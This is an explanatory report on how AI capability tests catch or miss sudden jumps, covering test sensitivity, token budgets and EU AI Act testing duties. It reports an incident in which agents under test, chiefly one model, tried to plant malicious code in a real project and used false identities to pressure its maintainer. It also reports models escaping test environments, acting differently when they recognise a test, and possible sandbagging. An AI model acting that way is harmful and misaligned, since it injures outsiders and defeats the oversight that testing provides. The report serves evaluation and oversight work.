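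Sensitivity is the rate at which the tests detect an ability at each level of the scale. If sensitivity is a constant *k*, the true level is *y* and the threshold is *c*, the probability that testers have missed the crossing is e^(−*k*(*y* − *c*)). If sensitivity varies, its integral from *c* to *y* replaces *k*(*y* − *c*). Testers have a 61% chance of missing a system one unit above the threshold if sensitivity is 0.5, and a 14% chance if it is 2.

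Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a threshold at level 5 on a scale that ends at 10. In their example, danger rises by one unit per time step.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of missing the crossing entirely | Average delay if they notice it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 at every level | Below 0.01% | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 steps |
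| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 steps |

The lower rows represent testers who have few good tests for anything much more dangerous than the threshold. If their tests near the threshold are also weak, they miss the crossing two times in five. Their average delay is shorter than in the second row only because many of the crossings that would have had the longest delays are never detected and are left out of the average, so an evaluator who judged tests by past delays alone would prefer the worse set.

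Testers need to prepare tests for abilities well beyond the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between these tests and tests for abilities just ahead of current systems. If testers look only for a distant threshold, they can't see the trend towards it, so nobody has a reason to prepare. Those who look only just ahead fall further behind over time, because they choose each new set of tests using an estimate that was already too low.

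Bova and colleagues find that delay in building tests is expensive. Developers who start late have less time to reach the same sensitivity, which requires spending more money at once. They also have a shorter record of how danger has grown, so it is harder to know what their tests should target. Competition makes both problems worse by shortening the time that companies allow for testing. Bova and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring developers to scale up in smaller steps if systems are already close to a threshold and past tests have underestimated them.

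In this model, the frequency of testing affects how early testers can notice that a system is too dangerous, while the chance of noticing at all depends on the tests' sensitivity. Suppose the tests have a sensitivity of 0.5 and a system ends up three units above the threshold. If it gets there one unit at a time, with a test after each, the chance that testers have noticed rises from 39% to 63% and then 78%. If it gets there in a single jump, the chance is also 78%, but testers can't notice until the system is already three units above the threshold.

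The same formula gives a rough safety margin. To have a 90% chance of an alarm by the time a system becomes dangerous, the developer must set the alarm lower by ln 10 / *k* units plus the amount the system can grow between tests. The first term is 4.6 units for a sensitivity of 0.5 and 1.2 units for a sensitivity of 2.

Anthropic's choice in 2024 to test less often but more thoroughly looks reasonable on these numbers, if the tests became much better. Suppose danger grows by one unit every three months. Moving from three-month to six-month intervals adds one unit to the margin. Raising sensitivity from 0.5 to 2 reduces the margin by about 3.5 units, which more than offsets the longer interval. Raising it from 2 to 2.5 reduces the margin by only about 0.2, so the company would do better to keep the shorter interval.

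Nobody can yet put real numbers into the formula. Bova and colleagues considered METR's tests of software skills and Apollo Research's tests of scheming, in which an AI deceives people to pursue its own aims, and found it hard to infer sensitivity from either. Real dangers also don't lie on one scale, and real tests can raise false alarms. The mathematical model is useful for comparing schedules, but a regulator couldn't use it to calculate the correct interval between tests.

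### Testing again after release

Better scaffolding can make a released model much more capable, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo. To catch such gains, testers can rerun the original tests on the same model, first with the original prompts and tools and then with the best now available. The first run checks that nothing else about the test has changed. The difference between the two results is the gain from the new methods. If the better result is close to a threshold, the model needs a full assessment and perhaps stronger safeguards.

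When the developer adds the tool, it can retest the model before customers get access. Amazon promises to re-evaluate a model before any major update that could meaningfully improve its abilities, and OpenAI's rule covers significant new features. When outsiders discover a way to improve a model, there is no launch for the developer to test before. Microsoft's check, done at least every six months, is partly meant to catch these gains by measuring progress in fine-tuning and tools. Six months is a long time if a single piece of software can have the effect it had on GPT-4 Turbo. A quick automated check every month, with a full assessment only when scores rise, would be a better use of the same effort.

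Rerunning existing tests can reveal improvements only in what those tests measure. Developers also need to watch how people use the model, because users may discover an ability that no one thought to test. For models with stronger safeguards, Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk remained acceptable. It suggested analysing past use and monitoring the results of programmes that reward people for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

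Most companies' policies include little about how they will handle changes after a model is trained. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 policies 10% or less for explaining how improvements after training affect the company's assessments. Nine scored 10% or less for having an internal process to identify new kinds of risk after release. Ten scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the company, such as attackers' growing skill or the falling cost of getting better performance from a model.

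A developer's options after a bad test result depend on how it released the model. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can remove a tool, add a filter or withdraw the model. If it has published the weights, people will keep their copies and can go on improving them. Later tests can still warn potential victims, but the developer's safety margin has to be wide enough at release to cover years of improvements by other people.

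## Can tests be relied on to catch a jump?

A test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have stopped it too early, withheld a useful tool or tested an early version of it. Its score is therefore usually only a lower bound on what it can do.

Tests can make a jump look smaller than it is if they underestimate the new model's ability by more than they underestimated the old one's. If they underestimated both by the same amount, the jump would appear at its full size. Suppose an old model's true ability is 50 points and it scores 45, while its successor's is 80 and it scores 60. The 30-point jump then looks like a 15-point one.

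### How much does the computing budget matter?

Testers usually limit test-time compute by setting a budget in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI and the company Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that testers need large budgets to measure recent models' cyber skills. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to other fields.

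They tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in five of them it was told whether each answer it submitted was right. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if the model kept repeating itself. When the record of its work grew too long, the model replaced the older parts with a summary. All the models used the same simple scaffold, so the results show what anyone could get without much special effort.

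| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
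| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The software gains are small mainly because testers already use large budgets there. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. But on HealthBench, even 16,000 tokens were nearly enough. Extra compute seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

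McFadyen and colleagues also reused UK AISI's results from two cyber tests, which brought the total to 12 models. The first test has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden data. About 8% of these tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million. The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

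A fixed token budget cuts off long tasks first, because they need more tokens. UK AISI found that the tokens needed rise roughly as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

A small token budget also makes progress look slower, because newer models make better use of a large one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept improving. UK AISI measured the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time, and found it was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

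UK AISI had earlier estimated, using the small budget, that this time horizon doubled every 4.7 months. If the whole trend were 60% steeper, it would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. The exact figures are shaky because the 14-hour estimate exceeds the longest task in the suite, which takes a person only 12 hours. But the direction fits the results from the other benchmarks.

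### What does this do to a threshold?

Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model can complete eight-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time. When tested with 2.5 million tokens, the best models reach that success rate only on two-hour tasks. The developer would conclude that models are two doublings away from the threshold, or about nine months at the slower rate, but the same models already exceed it when given 50 million tokens.

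A threshold therefore needs to specify a token budget. The right budget depends on which attackers the developer is worried about, because a government can spend far more on an attack than a lone criminal. It also rises as tokens get cheaper. If the price falls tenfold, a criminal who could afford 2.5 million tokens can afford 25 million, and a model that was below the threshold with the smaller budget may exceed it with the larger one.

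Raising the budget also changes the test, so developers have to rerun their older models for a fair comparison. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range. A developer that can't do this needs a wider safety margin.

### Saturated tests and weak elicitation

Larger token budgets also make tests too easy sooner. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its cyber suite, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, UK AISI kept this cap so that results would stay comparable, and said that without it success rates would be so high that time horizons "become impossible to calculate". The cap keeps the test usable by limiting the models' performance.

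The suite still showed UK AISI that something had changed, because both models performed well above the earlier trend. But UK AISI could not tell how large the change was, or whether it was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

Weak elicitation can hide an ability even on a test that is hard enough. Allowing a model to submit more than one answer raised its score by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was 14 points on HealthBench, where a larger token budget alone had made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each one was right, and 9 when it wasn't.

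These figures count a task as solved if any of the answers is correct. That is reasonable for hacking, because a hacker can see whether an exploit worked, but it can overstate the risk from someone trying to grow a virus, who may have no way to tell which of ten sets of instructions is right. Testers should choose the scoring method that matches the threat.

### When the test itself caused an incident

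UK AISI tests models under permissive conditions to find out the most they can do. In July 2026 this testing went wrong. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its researchers were comparing an old and a new cyber range (a simulated network for models to attack). They ran seven models a total of 122 times, with access to the open internet and with the developers' cyber filters switched off.

In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented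 it.

The activity began on 25 July. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Several things had contributed to the activity. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve legitimately. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. UK AISI had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The models had outgrown the test's precautions, as they can outgrow a developer's safeguards.

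Anthropic had four incidents of its own, all in cyber tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that UK AISI has since stopped giving models open internet access by default in its cyber tests. UK AISI is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. These changes seem clearly worth making, but a real attacker has internet access, so a model tested without it may look weaker than it would be in that attacker's hands.

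The incident also shows how different a test task can be from real harm. The task was to retrieve a piece of data, so its score would not have included an attempt to deceive a stranger. A test can also exaggerate the danger. In later simulations by UK AISI, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. That figure is not an estimate of how often such an attack would succeed, because it counts only attempts. When Mythos 5 made a real attempt in July, a person stopped it.

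The gap between test scores and real-world risk is wider in biology. UK AISI reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Someone making a weapon would also need materials, practical skill and time, none of which these tests measure. A jump in these scores is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that the risk has risen by the same amount.

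### What if the model recognises the test?

Some tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and a model that recognises such a test may behave differently in it. If the targets seem simulated, the model may attack them more freely than it would attack real people, so the test overstates the risk. The test understates the risk if the model behaves better than usual, as it may when its behaviour seems to be under review.

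In October, UK AISI (2026) published an account of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, including that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

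A developer that asked Mythos 5 only about right and wrong would therefore have got a falsely reassuring result. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks and so biased its reasoning towards conclusions that let it continue. They call their evidence for this fairly indirect.

They then ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges, with between two and five runs of each.

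| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for stopping in other runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
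| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. They were also much more likely to mention that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. Better training may have made the newer models less willing to attack, the models may have become better at recognising this kind of test, or both.

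The two scores of zero have different weaknesses. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something got in its way, so a jump in ability could turn its good result into a bad one even if its inclinations stayed the same. OpenAI's next two models did attack, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Opus 5.5 usually stopped because it considered the attack wrong or out of scope, but it may have known that it was being tested.

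Zero attacks in 300 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, if the runs are independent. At that rate, a model given a million similar tasks would attempt about 10,000 attacks.

The GPT-6 Astra figure is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89% of runs, the model's output described its tool results as made up, so the model may have behaved worse than it would have outside a simulation. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously when a model's output describes everything as unreal. In July, Mythos 5 acted on much the same assumption, which was wrong.

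A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would still be a lower bound, but its real ability might be much higher. Ordinary testing mistakes affect harmless and dangerous skills alike, whereas a model might underperform only on the tests that would lead to restrictions. The July investigation doesn't show how often this happens, because it measured what models chose to do, not whether they were hiding abilities. For now, a low score deserves less confidence if the model often recognises tests than if it rarely does.

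### Better tests and their limits

The most direct remedy is to elicit more of a model's ability by giving it several attempts, good tools and a range of token budgets. UK AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve harder tasks. Cost is the main obstacle. Five attempts at each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks could use up to 17.75 billion tokens at the larger budget, 20 times as many as at the smaller one.

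Outside testers also need suitable access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, testers can only send the model questions and read its outputs, though they might still get a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse requests. The middle level adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and substantial information about how the developer built and tested the model. At the highest, testers can examine all the model's internals and fine-tune it.

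Charnock and colleagues suggest the middle level of access for models with significant capability jumps and the highest for step changes. But people may not know how large a jump is until someone has tested the model properly. It would be safer to start with generous access for any major new model and reduce it for minor updates.

Giving testers more access brings security risks, since they could leak secrets or misuse a version of the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and secure document rooms. Getting enough time for testing may be harder. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to fix a faulty test or run one that takes several days.

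When testing at the largest compute budgets is too expensive, testers can measure a model at several smaller ones and extend the curve. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a UK AISI study of seven models, found that performance rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with no plateau. If a model completes 8 steps of an attack with 1 million tokens and 12 with 10 million, testers would expect about 16 with 100 million. But McFadyen and colleagues found that two of their five models plateaued on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one, so a straight-line forecast would eventually have been too high for both.

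A curve can also flatten because the model stops working before it has used its budget. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that on one set of long tasks, the share of runs still going fell from 81% early in the budget to 44% later. GPT-5.5 ranked seventh for improvement per unit of budget but second for improvement per unit of time spent working. It might achieve much more if someone made it keep going.

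Training also affects the curve. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to solve problems within 4,000 tokens. It did 35 points better than the original at that budget but 30 points worse at 64,000, because it had learned to stop early. Frontier models may behave differently, but a forecast based on one model's curve could fail badly for a successor trained differently.

Extra compute doesn't help equally with every task, either. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger compute budgets raised success on a benchmark of cyberattack skills but didn't meaningfully improve it on a defensive one. One benchmark of each kind is weak evidence that attackers gain more than defenders, but testers should at least measure offensive and defensive skills separately.

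Open-ended testing can reveal behaviour that fixed tasks miss. Testers give a model a broad goal, then read through what it did instead of only checking whether it succeeded. UK AISI learned about most of the July behaviour by reviewing its records, then turned what it found into the 100 scenarios that it could run on other models. Such reviews are slow, hard to repeat exactly and dependent on the reviewers' judgement. The tests also need tight containment, because they are meant to let the model do something unexpected.

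Finally, testers should state their assumptions by reporting the model version, the budget, the tools, the number of attempts, the feedback and any signs that the model recognised the test. *Long-Horizon Scaling* also recommends reporting how much of the budget the model used. A developer could then write that a model was below a threshold with 50 million tokens and five attempts, which is much easier to challenge than a statement that the model is safe. The assumptions may still be wrong, but the next tester can see which ones to change.

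### Which jumps would tests catch?

Current tests would probably catch a large jump in a familiar skill that a computer can score, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. They caught one in Mythos Preview, even with a small budget and a nearly saturated test. The main uncertainty is how large such a jump is, and a cautious developer can respond before knowing exactly.

Tests are more likely to miss a jump that appears only in tasks lasting days or weeks, because few such tasks exist and they are expensive to run. Tests could also miss a jump that depends on a tool or method the testers didn't try. UK AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test, so a small set of tasks could hide even a broad improvement. Tests would probably detect a jump in biology knowledge quickly, but could leave its effect on real danger unclear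 for months.

A change in how a model tends to behave would be even harder to catch, particularly if it causes harm only rarely or if the model can detect most tests. In those cases, a developer would learn more from closely monitoring the model's ordinary work than from repeating the same tests.

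## What does European Union law require?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to test their most capable general-purpose models and reduce the risks those models pose. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act contains few details about how or when to test. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

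### Which models does the Act cover?

The testing duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Systemic risk is risk that comes specifically from such capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread on a large scale.

The Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. It presumes that a model belongs to the class once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The largest known training run used about 50 times that amount. The Commission can also add a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. A small model with a surprising ability can therefore come under the rules, but only after someone notices the ability.

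Companies must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of these models, as the Commission explains on its AI Act help desk. The Commission can therefore learn that a model is coming before anyone can test it.

Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, imposes four duties. The company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. The article sets no interval between tests and doesn't mention sudden gains in ability.

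The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter criticised the compute threshold when the final text came out. In a statement at the start of the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies. Estimates suggested hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years, most of them well behind the frontier. The chairs wanted the Commission to update the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or consider thresholds based partly on capability.

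The figure is out of date, but a threshold that is too low mainly wastes effort, while a higher one could miss a jump that comes from better methods. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a company whose training was ten times as efficient as its rivals' could match their 10^27 FLOP model without exceeding it. A capability threshold would cover that model, but only after someone had tested it.

### Why do companies sign a voluntary code?

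The Act binds every company that offers such a model in the EU. The Code is one way of showing compliance, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may use other appropriate methods instead. A company that uses other methods must convince the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, that they satisfy Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects companies that sign the Code to have less paperwork and more legal certainty.

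That helps explain why companies would sign a safety chapter that, in CSET's view, goes far beyond current industry practice. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law, according to the Code's stated objectives, which one of its vice-chairs reproduces on an unofficial website (Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*).

The Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code. By the end of July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing it, while Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta therefore does not have to follow the Code's specific procedures, but it must still comply with Article 55.

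### What must a signatory do before release?

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce risk. The Framework must define measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Under Measure 1.1, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions.

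These forecasts make jumps easier to recognise. If a company expects to reach the next tier in 18 months but gets there in six, the AI Office can see from the Framework that the company underestimated its pace. But the forecasts cover only risks for which the company has defined tiers.

Measure 1.2 requires lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. The company chooses the trigger points and must justify them in its Framework. If the results are worrying, it must test more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full risk assessment. Whatever the results, it must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

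The full assessment must meet much higher standards. Testers must be as skilled at drawing out the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it, for example by adjusting test-time compute, adding tools or fine-tuning. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests, whereas outside testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company must include qualified outside evaluators unless it searched for them and found none, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

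A capability jump could go unnoticed under that last exception. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. If both models score close to the maximum, the newer one could be much more capable and still appear to qualify. The company must also allow for measurement error and have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased. An honest company would therefore look at other evidence when scores are near the maximum.

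Measure 3.2 deals most directly with unexpected abilities. It requires open-ended testing for surprising behaviour, the limits of a model's capabilities and emergent properties. This usefully supplements fixed benchmarks, whose scores would not have revealed Mythos 5's attacks in July. But the Code doesn't set a minimum amount of open-ended testing, so a company could comply with a fairly brief exercise if it could defend it as appropriate to the risk.

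The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that accounts for capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation and the possible failure of safeguards. These are the right factors, but the Code sets no minimum size for the margin. In the earlier example of a model that becomes dangerous at 80 points, a company that expected 2 points of growth instead of 10 could set its limit at 68 instead of 60. The AI Office would then have to judge whether the company's forecast was reasonable.

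Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. If it doesn't, or if the risk is likely to become unacceptable soon, it must first act, for example by withholding the model, strengthening safeguards or tightening security, and then reassess the risk. This rule covers training and internal use as well as release. Anthropic dropped a similar promise from its voluntary policy in February 2026, so the Code is now stricter than that policy on this point, although each company still defines what counts as acceptable.

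### What happens after release?

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model once it is on the market. They can do this by collecting reports from users, paying people who find flaws or watching public forums for new uses. They must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. These evaluators could find abilities that the company's own testers missed. A company can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

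For every model on the market, the company must also give the AI Office a Model Report with the test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires an update whenever something materially undermines those reasons. Its examples include further training, new tools and more test-time compute. If the company makes such a change, it must finish a new full assessment and update the report before customers get the changed model. If the cause is external, such as an outsider's discovery of a better way to use the model, the company has "a reasonable amount of time".

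A company must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip this update in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools or resources haven't changed since the last report.
- The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the company has identified.

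The first exception is risky because a company that doesn't retest may not know about a change. In practice, though, the rule on material changes probably matters more than the six-month deadline. Anthropic released new versions of Fable in June, September and November 2026, so none of them was its newest model for six months.

The larger gap concerns models used only inside the company. A Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts a shorter interim report. The six-monthly updates apply only to models on the market. A company could therefore use a much stronger model internally for months before it had to send the AI Office a full set of test results.

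### What did the drafters change?

Earlier drafts of the Code were more specific about testing during training. The European Commission published the second draft on 19 December 2024 and the third in March 2025. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* quotes the relevant part of the third.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute trigger during training | Example: every two- to fourfold rise in effective compute | Same example | Training compute, with no figure |
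| Other examples of triggers during development | None | Stages of training, wider access, new tools, training loss, test scores | Time, stages of development, wider access, new tools, test-time compute |
| Before internal use | Risk assessment focused on model evaluations and safeguards | Example: a check before more people get access | A lighter evaluation, if the company chooses wider access as a trigger |
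| After release | Reassessment at least every six months | Not covered in the quoted passage | Six-monthly report for the most capable models, with exceptions |

The two- to fourfold figure was only an example, so removing it took away a reference point rather than a binding rule. With the figure in the text, a company that tested only after a tenfold rise would have had to explain why it differed so much from the example. The AI Office can still demand a justification, but the Code no longer gives a number to compare the company's threshold with.

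The final text also refers to training compute rather than effective compute, so it doesn't count gains from better algorithms and data. Suppose a company doubles its training compute and makes its methods three times as efficient. A rule that requires a test after every fourfold rise would apply if the company counted effective compute, which rises sixfold, but not if it counted training compute.

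In return, the final wording covers more of the ways a model can improve, including extra test-time compute, which a rule based only on training would miss. A company that combines these triggers carefully can catch more than the second draft's example would have, but the wording also leaves room for a careless company to choose a few convenient points and argue that they are appropriate.

Companies and commentators had objected to the drafts for opposite reasons. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called parts of that draft too complex and inflexible. Inference Magazine counted 107 uses of "appropriate" in the safety section and feared that this wording gave the AI Office too much discretion.

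Inference Magazine also objected to the burden of testing at every milestone. Multiple-choice tests need little computing power, but they don't measure how much a model helps a beginner with a difficult engineering project. A more informative test might need 100 copies of the model working on a long task, using computing power that researchers want for other experiments. If six copies succeeded, the company would still have to decide whether that was enough to stop training. The final Code partly answers this objection by allowing quick tests at trigger points and reserving the more demanding ones for the full assessment. That compromise seems sensible, provided the quick tests are sensitive enough to show when a full assessment is needed.

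### One model with a jump in mid-training

Suppose a signatory plans to train a model with 8×10^26 FLOP over 80 days, or 10^25 FLOP a day. The model will reach the Act's threshold after one day. The company knows this in advance, so it notifies the Commission before training starts.

Its Framework defines a cyber risk tier as the ability to complete a simulated 20-step attack on a company network. The developer forecasts that its models will reach this tier in about a year. To leave a safety margin, it will treat the risk as unacceptable once a model completes 12 steps, unless stronger safeguards are in place. It chooses to run quick tests at 10^26 FLOP and after each doubling.

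The model completes three steps on day 10, four on day 20 and 13 on day 40. The company then has to investigate further, and by its own criteria it can't continue training until it has made the risk acceptable, perhaps by improving security around the weights. Its forecast also looks wrong, so it should reassess its Framework. If it revises the Framework, it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

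A second company has the same model but has planned quick tests only at the end of training and before release. It discovers the jump on day 80, after protecting a much more dangerous model for 40 days with security chosen for a weaker one. The AI Office might object that these trigger points weren't appropriate, but the Code doesn't plainly rule them out. If the second company had started at the same point and tested after every two- to fourfold rise, as in the drafts' example, it would also have found the jump on day 40.

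Both companies then have to complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, including open-ended tests and, in most cases, outside evaluation. If one of them later adds a tool that makes the model much better at hacking, it must assess the model and tool together before customers can use them. If a company never sells the model, it does not have to produce a Model Report. The AI Office could use its legal powers to request information, but it would need some reason to do so.

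### How has the Commission used its powers?

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model to run its own evaluations, and require a company to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

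The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls a technical compliance dialogue, in which its staff discuss a company's methods and ask for improvements. If this doesn't work, it can use its formal powers. The talks may bring changes faster than a legal case, but outsiders see little of them. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes a complaint by the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, that Europe had responded to the summer's first autonomous intrusion with "silence".

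That intrusion and one other case have become the first big test of the law. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time to demand information from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break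 out of. On 9 October, the Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies questioned. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

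On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Does the Act apply to research?

The planned investigations may depend on whether a research exemption applies. Some lawyers argue that it exempts both incidents from the Act because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

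Article 55 gives the Commission's side some support, since it requires companies to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. That word would have little effect if everything a company did before release were exempt. But the lawyers can reply that a general duty doesn't override a specific exemption, and the dispute could end up in the EU's courts.

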